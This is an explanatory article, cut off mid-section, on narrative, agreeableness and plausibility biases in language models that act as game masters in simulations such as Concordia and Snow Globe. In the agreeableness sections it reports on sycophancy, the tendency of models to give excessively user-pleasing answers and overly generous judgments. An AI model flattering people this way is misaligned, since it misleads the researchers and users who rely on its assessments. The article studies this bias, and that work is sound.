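# Narrative and Plausibility Bias in Language-Model Game Masters

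## How a language-model game master decides what happens

In a growing number of social and political simulations, language models play all the parts. Some act as players, each producing the words and choices of a person, a company or a state. Another acts as game master, reading what the players attempt and writing what happens. It decides, for example, whether a letter arrives, whether voters believe a rumour, or whether a patrol opens fire. Each of these decisions is a ruling, and wargamers call making rulings "adjudication".

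Researchers use these simulations to study elections, markets and crises, so it matters whether the rulings follow real-world odds. They may not, because language models learn from text that includes stories, where events such as border ambushes are far more common than in reality, and developers then train the models to be pleasant assistants. A game master may therefore have a prior, a tendency to favour certain outcomes before it processes the details of the case. A narrative prior favours outcomes that suit a story or genre. An agreeableness prior favours outcomes that are pleasant, cooperative or resolved. A plausibility prior favours outcomes that read as typical, whatever their real frequency. A more hopeful view is that designers can limit any such tendency with written rules, dice and model settings.

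The game master's role is older than computers. Asterisk's *Shall We Play a Game*, an interview with the historian Jon Peterson, traces wargaming from Prussian military headquarters to the basement of Gary Gygax, who co-created Dungeons & Dragons. That history includes Strategos, a nineteenth-century American wargame by Charles Totten, whose rules the hobbyist Dave Wesely adapted around 1970. Peterson writes on his blog Playing at the World (2013) that the most important feature of Strategos was an impartial official who determines the results of the players' actions. With such an official, "anything can be attempted". If a player wants to bribe a ferryman and no rule covers it, the official can decide whether the ferryman takes the money. For doubtful cases, the old instructions, quoted in Abre o Jogo's *Notas do primeiro DM* (2014), advised expressing the case as a ratio and rolling dice.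 Tabletop role-playing games kept this official and named the role game master. A language model acting as game master has the same freedom to decide what happens.

### One turn in Concordia

Concordia is an open-source simulation library from Google DeepMind, and its developers have published the order in which the steps of a simulation run. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). It is still in use. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces a no-code web version with 38 ready-made scenarios, some for policy analysis and cybersecurity.

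In the original design the game master has a memory of past events and a set of components, small modules that each follow one aspect of the world, such as who is where or who owns what. A turn for one player goes like this:

1. The components refresh their records, and the game master sends the player the part that this player may know. A location component, for example, reveals the player's own whereabouts and hides everybody else's.
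2. The player replies with an attempt in plain English, such as "Bob calls Alice."
3. The game master gathers the components' descriptions into one text, adds the attempt, and works through a chain of written reasoning to an event statement. This is a sentence that fixes what has happened: "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond."
4. The event statement goes into the game master's memory, and the components update themselves from it.
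5. Players who noticed the event receive an observation of it. If the game master judges that a player did not notice, that player receives nothing.
6. The game master checks whether any component calls for an end to the episode. If none does, play goes on.

In step 3, the language model rules that Alice misses the call; no code determines this. Vezhnevets and colleagues write the event statement as a random draw from the model's probabilities, given the attempt and the described state of the world. Once the statement is in memory, it counts as fact in later rulings, so an odd early ruling can distort the rest of the run.

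A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money, votes or location, that ordinary code tracks so that the language model cannot change it freely. In one of the library's sample scenarios, players trade magic beans, and the game master's code can reject a payment if the buyer lacks the coins. But unless somebody has written a rule for theft, the model decides whether a thief takes the beans on the way to market, and its biases can affect the outcome. Designers can leave fewer outcomes to the model, since a component may also contain a differential equation or another conventional simulator.

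To rule on an attempt, a game master has to judge whether it is possible and, if so, how it turns out. *Skill Check* (2023) proposes a small test of the first judgment. A game master describes a situation, a player attempts something that contradicts it, and the model under test has to rule on the attempt. In one example, a fire blocks a door and the player cannot use anything in the backpack, but takes a bucket of water from it anyway. The model allowed this, then wrote that there was not nearly enough water to put out the flames. The test rightly counts the ruling as a failure, because the model allowed an impossible action. Scoring only whether the player's plan succeeded would have missed the error.

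Concordia has changed since 2023. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, game masters are now entities like the players, clocks are optional, and a separate "engine" structures the exchange between game masters and players. A designer assembles a game master from parts and can let the language model invent freely, constrain it with hard-coded limits, or do something in between. Because Concordia game masters can vary this much, a measurement of bias applies only to the model and configuration tested.

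### Who needs the true odds

Not everyone who runs a simulation wants realistic rulings. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three purposes. The Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems and needs a fair, repeatable testbed, as in the contest that researchers have run on Concordia. The Dramatist wants a good story. The Simulationist wants to model real social or causal processes, which the paper describes as wanting a "little pocket universe without fudging", a phrase from the 2004 essay on role-playing games by Ron Edwards that it adapts. Players use "fudging" to mean that a game master secretly changes a result to make the game more enjoyable.

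Whether a ruling is a fault depends on the purpose of the simulation. A Dramatist has no reason to object to a duel in every third scene. An Evaluationist can accept a strange world if it is equally strange for all contestants, though a bias towards happy endings would still reward whichever contestant gambles on trust. For a Simulationist, any departure from the real odds is a defect. Vezhnevets and colleagues accept that one scenario cannot serve all three purposes equally well, and give the example of a conflict between letting narrative satisfaction decide outcomes and keeping the physical world consistent. They propose choosing a purpose and configuring the game master for it, which works only as far as configuration can override the language model's existing biases.

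A game master that got the frequencies right would still not give the Simulationist everything. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) distinguish reproducing a pattern from having a plausible account of what produces it. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers but reveal nothing about how people multiply. They argue that a simulation that only reproduces patterns cannot test what would happen under an untried policy. A game master's good match on known crises is therefore weaker support for its rulings on new ones than it looks.

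Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the environment often drives a simulation's outcome, and that the field is wrong to focus mostly on whether the players sound like real people. They argue that the same population can behave quite differently when voting rules, prices or enforcement change, even if nobody's preferences do. They do not single out game masters, but in a Concordia-type simulation the game master writes much of the environment. If they are right, a flaw in the game master's work could matter more than an unconvincing player.

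### A lean and how to see it

Suppose a player attempts an action a when the simulated world is in state s. P(e|s,a) is the true chance that an event e follows, and Q(e|s,a) is the chance that the game master rules that e happens. The game master is unbiased if Q equals P for every possible event, and biased to the extent that Q differs from P in a consistent direction.

P and Q are both hard to measure. P can't be observed for a single case, and an invented country has no historical record from which to estimate it. The usual substitute is a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in the relevant class of real cases, so two people who disagree about the relevant class will disagree about P. Measuring Q requires counting the model's rulings. Asking the model for the odds isn't enough because, as *Bias Cascade* (2026) points out in a discussion of players, a model may describe a distribution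 correctly and still not sample from it reliably. Different sentences can describe the same event, so someone has to sort the event statements into classes before counting.

A simple model of bias multiplies each true chance by a weight and rescales:

Q(e|s,a) = P(e|s,a) × w(e) / Z

Here w(e) is the weight that the game master's habits give to event e, and Z is the sum of P × w over all possible events. Dividing by Z makes the values of Q add up to one. If all the weights are equal, Q equals P. The model and the example that follows are illustrations, not findings about any real system, and the example's numbers are invented.

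Two states have troops on a disputed border, and one moves a patrol up to the line. Suppose that in situations like this the next month brings no change 90% of the time, a settlement 7% of the time and an armed clash 3% of the time. If the game master weights a clash ten times as heavily as the other outcomes, the weighted values are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.30. These sum to 1.27, so the chance of a clash becomes 0.30/1.27, or about 24%. The table shows this case and two others, with rounded figures. Its last column gives the chance that two separate rulings on the same standoff differ.

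| Game master | No change | Settlement | Clash | Two rulings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 90% | 7% | 3% | 18% |
| Tenfold weight on a clash | 71% | 6% | 24% | 44% |
| Tenfold weight on a settlement | 55% | 43% | 2% | 51% |
| All odds squared | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1% |

The extra weight on a clash is what a narrative prior would do if the genre calls for a fight. The extra weight on a settlement is the agreeableness prior. Squaring the odds amounts to using the true chance itself as the weight, so that whatever is common becomes more so, and this is the plausibility prior in its simplest form. (A less simple form would favour whatever sounds typical, and that need not be the most common outcome.)

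"No change" is the most likely ruling in every row, so anyone who reads one transcript will probably see a quiet border, whichever game master wrote it. The rows differ more over a longer run. Over ten independent rulings on the standoff, the chance of at least one clash is about 26% at the true odds and about 93% with the tenfold weight.

The last column shows the noise floor, which is the share of outcomes that change when the same game master rules again on the same cases. A low noise floor is not evidence of accuracy, although noise is easy to confuse with bias. Even a perfect game master would have some noise because the world it models is uncertain. In the standoff, 18% of its pairs of rulings would differ. The game master that squares the odds would be far more consistent, with about 1% of pairs differing, but it would almost never produce a war or a peace.

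Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise and reveals the lean, but it can take many runs. In a hundred rulings at the true odds, the share of clashes has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A test of that size would clearly expose a game master that produces clashes 24% of the time, but it could easily miss one that produces them 5% of the time. A more serious kind of noise arises when Q itself shifts with the wording of a prompt or the format of a memory. Li and Tao complain that much of the literature presents a few chosen transcripts as evidence of realism and seldom measures how much results vary between runs. Readers cannot tell from such evidence whether a result reflects a lean or chance.

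A steady bias sometimes partly cancels out when a researcher only compares two policies. Suppose a policy doubles the true chance of a clash from 3% to 6% and lowers the chance of "no change" by the same amount. Under the tenfold weight, the simulated chance rises from 24% to 39%. The ratio between the odds with and without the policy is still correct, at a little over 2, but the rise in percentage points is five times too large. Squaring the odds distorts the ratio as well and shrinks the rise to less than half a point. Extreme biases remove the difference altogether. In an example from *Bias Cascade*, again about players, human cooperation rises from 1/4 to 3/4 between two conditions while the model's rate stays at 1, so no later correction could recover the effect from the simulated figures.

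One weakness of the weight model is that it can fit any Q that gives impossible events zero probability, by setting w to Q divided by P. It makes predictions only if the same weights hold across many cases, for example if fights get the same boost in boardroom scenarios as in border scenarios. The model also can't account for impossible events such as the bucket in the backpack, because their true probability is zero and no weight can raise it.

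### Where the weights could come from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of text, and so to assign probabilities to possible continuations. These probabilities reflect how often people write about events rather than how often the events happen. A quiet month on a border, for example, produces little writing. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, often by training it on human preferences.

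*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a common two-step recipe for post-training. First, a reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Then the language model is trained to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the exact optimum, which multiplies each answer's probability under the earlier model by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same result and calls it an exponential tilt.

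This is the equation for Q again, with exp(reward/β) as the weight. With β at 1, an answer gets ten times the weight of another if its reward is about 2.3 higher, and with β at 0.1 a difference of 0.23 is enough. If raters mildly prefer answers in which people reconcile, and the penalty is light, the model could end up strongly favouring settlements.

The parallel is imperfect. The earlier model takes the place of the true odds, so the tilt comes on top of whatever pretraining got wrong about the world. The reward also applies to a whole answer, not to an event. An event's weight is therefore an average over all the ways the earlier model would have told it, and a tactful account of a clash may well score higher than a clumsy account of a treaty. Real training methods also only approximate the optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes. The mathematics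 makes a lean easy to understand, but it does not give the size of the lean, or even its direction, for any particular game master.

The same formula squares the odds if the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the earlier model and β is 1. This concentrates probability on the likely answers, which researchers call sharpening. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares sharpening with training on real task rewards and finds that training a model to sharpen itself is highly unstable. In the limit, such a model produces only the sequences that were most likely under the earlier model. The penalty for moving away from the earlier model helps prevent this kind of collapse. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states that the optimal policy degenerates without this penalty.

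However, sharpening favors the most probable sentences, which may not describe the most probable event. Suppose a game master would report a ceasefire 40% of the time, always in the same sentence, and a skirmish 60% of the time, using one of a hundred equally likely sentences. If sharpening squares the probability of each sentence and rescales the results, the ceasefire's probability rises to about 98% because it is concentrated in a single sentence, while the skirmish's is spread over a hundred.

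## The view that game masters make events too dramatic

On this view, game masters have a narrative prior strong enough to distort their rulings, so they write too few quiet months and too many ambushes, defections and riots.

No single author seems to hold the whole view. Its parts come from game design, linguistics and wargaming, mostly from people who were studying something else. Together they give good reason to suspect that game masters make events too dramatic, but the direct evidence is much more limited.

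### The duty to entertain

Tabletop role-playing added keeping the players entertained to the duties of the wargame official. Developers have passed that duty on to language models. *CriticaLLM* (2026) presents an automated game master for tabletop games that must follow the rules, adapt to the players, and work on "creating an original and engaging story". In this design, neither the game master nor the players should be able to change the main plot dramatically during play, so the plot partly determines the large outcomes before anyone acts.

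Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, built a benchmark of 100 interactive stories from film synopses. The game master has to react logically to each action and steer play towards events that matter to the plot. In *Iron Man*, for example, the plot requires the hero to be wounded and captured. A player who uses advanced gadgets to avoid capture counts in the benchmark as trying to dodge the story, although the gadgets might work in a simulation of the real world.

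A developer who chooses a game master by how engaging its narration scores could also easily end up selecting for drama. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to rate each round of narration from 1 to 5 for how engaging it is. Other scores cover the main character's consistency, the quality of the choices on offer and the correct application of the rules, but none covers whether events happen at a believable rate. The models told engaging stories but often applied the rules inconsistently.

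Some designs rule out quiet turns. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) describes a story manager that triggers an available event whenever the player proposes no action. That suits a Dramatist, but a Simulationist needs turns in which nobody acts and nothing happens.

Designers make these choices, and someone who wants realism can choose differently. If a game master still made events too dramatic when instructed to be realistic, the tendency would have to come from training.

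### What people bother to write down

Game masters could pick up a tendency toward drama from pretraining through reporting bias, the gap between what happens and what people write about. Researchers usually credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. As *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) recounts, "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example closer to a game master's work, in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

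Text contains too many unlikely events and too few likely ones, but it hardly ever describes impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that a model trained on it may therefore recognise impossible events but still predict unlikely events about as often as likely ones. This would be a serious weakness in a game master, because most rulings depend on telling likely events from unlikely ones.

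Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models including GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* likewise credits large collections of commonsense facts with solving the older problem of reporting bias in text, and instead looks for it in models that handle images. But colour is an easy case, because one sentence can teach a model that bananas are yellow, while very little text states how often tense months end without incident.

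It is also unclear how much of the training text consists of stories. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that narrative content is spread unevenly across sources, so a model's exposure to stories depends on the mixture its developer chose. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) hypothesizes that models inherit narrative biases from pretraining, but notes that the effect of narrative training text on narrative tasks is largely uninvestigated. Pretraining on stories is therefore a reasonable explanation for overly dramatic events, but the size of its effect is unknown.

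### Snow Globe and its "cohesive narrative"

The best evidence for this view comes from Snow Globe, a wargame system that Hogan and Brennen (2024) introduced in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. Language models can play the leaders in a crisis and also act as game master. The leaders first state their plans without seeing each other's. The game master then receives the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month", with the time step changed to suit the game.

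Hogan and Brennen also wanted rulings to include events that no leader had ordered, such as riots or terrorism, which wargamers call "nature". They describe this task as difficult but say that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" solved it surprisingly easily. They also argue that open-ended wargames can work only because models hallucinate, or make things up.

A game master needs some way to produce surprises. Real crises contain many events that no government planned, and a game master that only carried out orders would produce too few of them. But the sentence calling for surprises doesn't specify how often they should happen. If it goes into the prompt on every move, it reduces the probability of an uneventful month to almost zero, whatever the model learned in training.

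In one published sample, two peace-minded leaders propose talks, trade and restraint, but the game master's account of the month still reads like an episode of a serial. Several leaders of a breakaway province unexpectedly defect, foreign governments threaten sanctions, and ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries. No war breaks out, but the ruling ends with the region's future hanging "in the balance".

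The main experiment used the same scenario. Azuristan and Crimsonia, two invented Central Asian countries with a few nuclear weapons each, both want the province of Tyriana, which has just declared independence. Each country's leader is either a "dove", told to avoid war no matter what, or a "hawk", told to put national goals first even if that means starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran each pairing 20 times, with a single move covering one year, and counted the games with armed conflict. The table adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from their counts.

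| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Games with armed conflict | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |

The experiment tested whether personas affect the outcome, and they do. The jump from 4 conflicts to 14 would be very unlikely by chance (p is about 0.004 in Fisher's exact test), although the step from 1 to 4 could easily be luck (p is about 0.34). Hogan and Brennen warn against putting "too much credence in the raw probabilities", and the wide intervals are one reason for caution. They don't report which model ran the 60 games or whether the prompt included the sentence about unexpected consequences.

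For the question of bias there is a deeper problem, which more runs would not fix. A war in Snow Globe depends on what the leaders plan and on what the game master makes of the plans:

chance of war = sum over all plans of P(plans | personas) × Q(war | plans)

The experiment measures only the left-hand side, the overall rate of war. In one hypothetical case, two hawks order an attack in 70% of games, and the game master reports the wars they ordered. In another, they order an attack in 40% of games, and the game master turns half of the remaining games into wars. Both cases give a 70% rate of war, but only the second game master makes events more dramatic. A researcher could tell the two apart by saving the plans from all 60 games and collecting new rulings on them, with and without "cohesive narrative" in the prompt. Even then, the correct rate of war would be unknown, because the two countries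 are invented and have no historical record for comparison.

The games between two doves come closest to isolating the game master's influence, because neither player wants a war. Armed conflict broke out in one of these 20 games. This is evidence against the game master leaning very strongly towards war, at least in this setup, but the interval for the rate of conflict reaches 24%, so a moderate lean is still possible. The count also leaves out drama short of armed conflict, such as the defections and unrest in the published sample.

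### Does asking for a story change what happens?

If the word "narrative" in a prompt matters, changing the genre while keeping the facts fixed should change the outcome. A search found no tests of this on game masters. The nearest evidence comes from models writing stories and models making forecasts.

For *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they request a story or an explanation. Judge models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on agency, sequence of events and world-building. Llama-3.1-8B's average score for events was 3.27 when the prompt requested a story and 1.49 when it requested an explanation.

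The researchers had also identified features inside the model that become more active on story-like text. When they switched these features off, the events score of the model's stories fell by about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.1 when they switched off the same number of random features. The model's tendency to tell stories can therefore be partly traced to specific features, and a single word in the prompt helps to trigger it.

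One of their examples resembles a game master's ruling. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unaltered model wrote about a rider who sees a car coming, swerves, hits a pothole and falls off, although nobody had requested an accident. With the features for agency switched off, it gave advice on repairing bicycles instead. However, the score measures how story-like a text is, not how dramatic it is. With a different group of features switched off, the model wrote about a flat tyre and a happy ride home, and that story scored nearly as high as the one about the accident. The models were also small text predictors without assistant training, so the result may not apply to the large assistants that now run simulations.

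Invention and storytelling may be connected too. If they are, the inventions Snow Globe relies on would tend to be story-like. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sui and others that hallucinated text is more narrative than truthful text. But when Liu and colleagues tested the idea by switching off narrative features in two models, the results were mixed. Both models got slightly better at preferring true answers over common misconceptions, while one got worse at choosing replies that stayed faithful to a supplied text.

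*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) kept the facts fixed more strictly. Twelve models forecast the answers to 334 questions about real events, using the same news summaries under two kinds of prompt. One kind asked directly for a probability, and the other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question.

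Eleven of the twelve models forecast worse in the script. Lu measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3, the best of the twelve on direct questions, scored 0.135 on those and 0.199 in the script.

So a fictional frame can make a model's probability estimates worse even when the model has the same information. This matters for any game master that receives its task as a story, but it doesn't show that models favour exciting outcomes. In the script, two versions of Claude Sonnet erred towards the middle, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The script prompt also included a statement that the two forecasters are never wrong, which may have distorted the answers. Lu added this wording because the models sometimes wrote scripts in which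 the experts sigh over a failed prediction. Those scripts are a small sign of narrative habit, since a wrong forecast makes a better scene than a correct one. Fiction does not always reduce accuracy. Lu tried a script because, in earlier work, GPT-4 had picked Grammy winners well when asked to tell a story about a family watching the ceremony.

The freedom a prompt allows probably matters as much as its genre. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 model calls, telling the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The looser the instruction, the more strongly texts with different starting points converged on similar properties. The study used older models and measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not drama. Still, a game master's job is much closer to continuing a text than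 rephrasing one, which leaves the model's own habits free to influence what it writes.

*Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) similarly found that, in model-generated role-playing sessions, the model repeatedly used stock supporting characters when the prompt named none. Several sessions included a character called Grimbold, who always appeared to warn the heroes of danger. But the plots varied widely, even between sessions that began from identical prompts.

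### What a model adds to the character it plays

Snow Globe could not separate a model's own tendencies from the personas in its prompts. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for players. They took 40 recent stories and scripts, stopped each one a little past the middle, and had language models play on from there with detailed personas. They then compared the results with the human author's continuation. Six models took turns as the players, while one separate model always acted as game master and decided the consequences of their actions.

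Their analysis has the same form as the weight model. The chance that a character takes an action is proportional to how strongly the persona calls for it, multiplied by the model's own tendency to produce it. To estimate that tendency, they reran each important decision with the same facts and history but without the persona.

In about three decisions out of four, the model without a persona chose an action that the persona would have accepted. When it differed, it was more often too cautious, choosing a weaker action than the persona called for in about one decision in six and a stronger one in about one in ten. When the persona called for force, threats, theft or deception, five of the six models still followed it in 79 to 87% of cases.

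The replayed stories were less dramatic overall than the originals. Only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas the human authors had resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 originals. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made the offer. In all six models' replays, she has neither accepted nor refused by the end.

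These results concern players and count against the dramatic view. They also suggest that the aggression in Snow Globe may have come from the hawks' instructions, with the game master mostly reporting it, although the models in the two studies are years apart. ANIMASK offers only weak evidence about the game master itself. Its game master had many chances to add drama when it decided consequences or played minor characters, and the stories were still dull. But Zhang and colleagues never tried a different model as game master, so its influence is unknown. They had also told the players "Never add drama for its own sake", which may partly explain the lack of drama.

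### The objection from flat stories

The main objection to the dramatic view is that language models are not very good at drama. ANIMASK's replays were flatter than the human continuations, and measurements of tension in stories written entirely by models suggest the same weakness. If models have difficulty building suspense when asked, they seem unlikely to add it to a wargame unintentionally.

One possible reply is that a simulation can be eventful without being suspenseful. Suspense requires doubt about how things will end, but a game master can fill every month with riots, defections and sanctions and still bring each crisis to a predictable close. Such a simulation would be dull to read and would still get the frequency of riots badly wrong. The Snow Globe sample, which piles up new troubles, partly fits this description, but the ANIMASK replays do not. ANIMASK's judge scored plot intensity,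 from quiet routine to open upheaval, separately from progress towards settling the central tension, and the replays scored below the human continuations on both measures for all six models.

A stronger reply is that all these comparisons are with human fiction, which is far more eventful than life. In the invented border standoff, the tenfold weight raised the chance of a clash from 3% to 24%. If half the chapters of thrillers set on such a border contain a clash, that game master is only about half as violent as the thrillers, and a critic could fairly call its stories flat, even though it produces eight times too many clashes.

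## The view that game masters make events too agreeable

Flat stories are a problem for the dramatic view, but they are predicted by the opposite view, that game masters have an agreeableness prior. On this view, post-training teaches a model to please people, so a game master built on that model lets too many disputes end in agreement and lets them end too soon.

Making settlements too likely also shortens crises, which leaves less time for a war to start. Suppose the invented border standoff continues until it ends in a settlement or a clash. At the true odds, it lasts ten months on average and ends in a clash 30% of the time. With the tenfold weight on settlements, it lasts a little over two months on average and ends in a clash about 4% of the time. The monthly chance of a clash falls only from 3% to 2%, so most of the drop comes from the shorter standoff.

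Most of the evidence for this view comes from models that write stories or play characters. A few studies test game masters directly, and their results are mixed.

### Happy endings that arrive early

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares film plots written by people with plots written by GPT-4. The researchers took 819 synopses of lesser-known films from Wikipedia, disguised the names, and had GPT-4 write a synopsis from each film's title, genre and opening situation. Trained readers then classified 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes change.

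| Main character's fortunes | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In human plots, a steady fall is about three times as common as a steady rise, while in GPT-4's plots, a steady rise is ten times as common as a steady fall. With the human plots as the starting point, GPT-4 gives a steady rise about 33 times the weight of a steady fall in the weight model. Under the exponential formula for post-training, a mild preference for happy endings among raters could produce that gap if the penalty is light.

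GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did, and the gap in mood between their plots widened from the midpoint on. Tian and colleagues offer training on human preferences only as "one possible explanation", and they did not test a version of GPT-4 without that training. The model is also several generations old.

Newer models still resolve their stories early. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured this with a method they call 100-Endings, which works as follows:

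1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads a story up to a certain sentence and writes 100 separate guesses at how it will end.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the real remainder of the story and decides whether the events match.
3. The share of guesses that fail to match is the story's unpredictability at that sentence.
4. The procedure repeats at every sentence between 10% and 99% of the way through. Averaging the results gives a score for the story, and averaging over stories gives a score for the group.

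The table shows the group scores. The late score covers only the last fifth of each story. The final column shows how much of a peak in unpredictability remains at the lowest point in the next ten positions.

| Stories | Mean | Late | Peak retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* fiction | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Amateur, curated | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| Amateur, uncurated | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
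| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

Late in a *New Yorker* story, about 61% of guesses are still wrong, compared with about 22% in a story by a leading model. When a model raises a doubt, it tends to resolve it within a few sentences. Five expert readers rated six of the generated stories for tension, and their ratings broadly followed the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The judging model matched the majority of readers on 68% of individual guesses, about as often as two readers agreed with each other.

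These results are good evidence of early resolution but much weaker evidence of agreeableness, because a story clearly heading for disaster from the first page would also score low. The guesses also come from a language model, which may predict other models' writing more easily than a human author's. Sui and colleagues kept the guessing and judging models separate from the ones that wrote the stories, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

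Instructions can also reduce this tendency. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote a detailed plan of what each scene should reveal and withhold, its late score rose from 0.137 to 0.340. Much of the early resolution is therefore a default that a game master's prompt might change.

### Chat rooms without quarrels

Conversations between simulated people are closer to social simulation than film plots are. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) put characters run by language models into chat rooms and gave each a social role and a topic to discuss. They tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families and compared the results with two large collections of chats between human crowd workers.

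The models' messages were more positive and repetitive than the human ones, and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. In one example, a character mentions a park in the first message, and the others keep talking about what they could do there instead of changing the subject. Messages from reasoning models were less cheerful than those from the other models, and the tone of OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from that of one of the two human collections. This is mildly encouraging for systems such as Concordia, whose game master reasons in writing before deciding what happens.

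The models also invented unusual casts of characters. Bian and colleagues had them make up social roles, sorted the roles by occupation, and compared each occupation's share with estimates for the world's workforce and with counts of occupation words in Google's digitised books.

| Occupation | World's workers | Roles invented by models | Mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6–62.2% | 52.2% |
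| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7–6.4% | 1.7% |

The book counts suggest that much of this skew comes from pretraining, before any rater has seen the model's answers. The skew could make a simulation more harmonious even with an unbiased game master, because a town of engineers and teachers may have less to fight about than one with a normal share of farm labourers.

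The human chats are a limited basis for comparison. Neither the crowd workers, who were paid to talk to strangers about hobbies or the news, nor the simulated characters had much reason to quarrel. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their setting had no competition or scarce resources. The models were more pleasant than people in small talk, but we can't infer from this how they behave when two characters want the same piece of land.

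### What raters reward

To explain the friendly tone, Bian and colleagues examined PRISM and UltraFeedback, two public collections of scored model answers that developers use in post-training. In both, higher-scored answers were more positive and stayed closer to the content of the prompt. A model trained on such scores would learn to be cheerful and stay on the subject, which is how the simulated characters behaved.

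Bian and colleagues say that the link is only a correlation. Cheerful answers may have scored well because they were also more helpful. Rewarding a cheerful tone is also different from rewarding peaceful events, although a model might generalise from one to the other.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the causal claim more firmly. They call sycophancy, the tendency to give excessively user-pleasing answers, a direct consequence of training models to follow instructions. They argue that a "friendly" model may be a worse simulator because real people are less agreeable, and that this could be harder to fix than a lack of variety. This is a position paper, so they mostly argue for these claims rather than test them. One remedy they propose is asking the model to predict behaviour as an expert instead of playing a persona. A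 game master's task is already closer to prediction, so a game master may be less sycophantic than a player.

There is also evidence that post-training is not the only cause. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested a Qwen3.5 model before and after instruction tuning as a judge of 327 expert-assessed research proposals. The untuned model recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and the tuned one 19.2%, while both recognised more than 92% of the strong ones. Both versions were therefore far too generous, and to about the same degree. This is only one model, and judging proposals is a different task from ruling on events, but switching to an untuned model may well not produce tougher rulings.

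### The smith and the sword

Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, studied early resolution in a simulated conflict. They call a model's tendency to converge on a dominant pattern "narrative gravity". In a quarrel, this usually means giving way so that the scene can end. They attribute the tendency largely to preference training.

The experiment uses one scene. In an Iron Age forge, a young warrior called Artai comes to collect a repaired sword from Enko, the smith. In one version Artai can pay, in another he has gambled away part of the money, and in the third he has no money and needs the sword to survive. Seven configurations of Google's Gemma models, with 4 to 31 billion parameters, played each version for six turns.

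Each model played every version once with plain prompts and once with a scaffold of extra code and prompts. The code scores how much pressure a character is under and picks one of four stances, from giving in to holding firm. Before writing the reply, the model may also write inner voices for the character, such as a selfish temptation or a painful memory. In one scaffolded session, Artai offers three of the ten coins he owes. Enko refuses to give up the sword for that and demands help repairing his roof.

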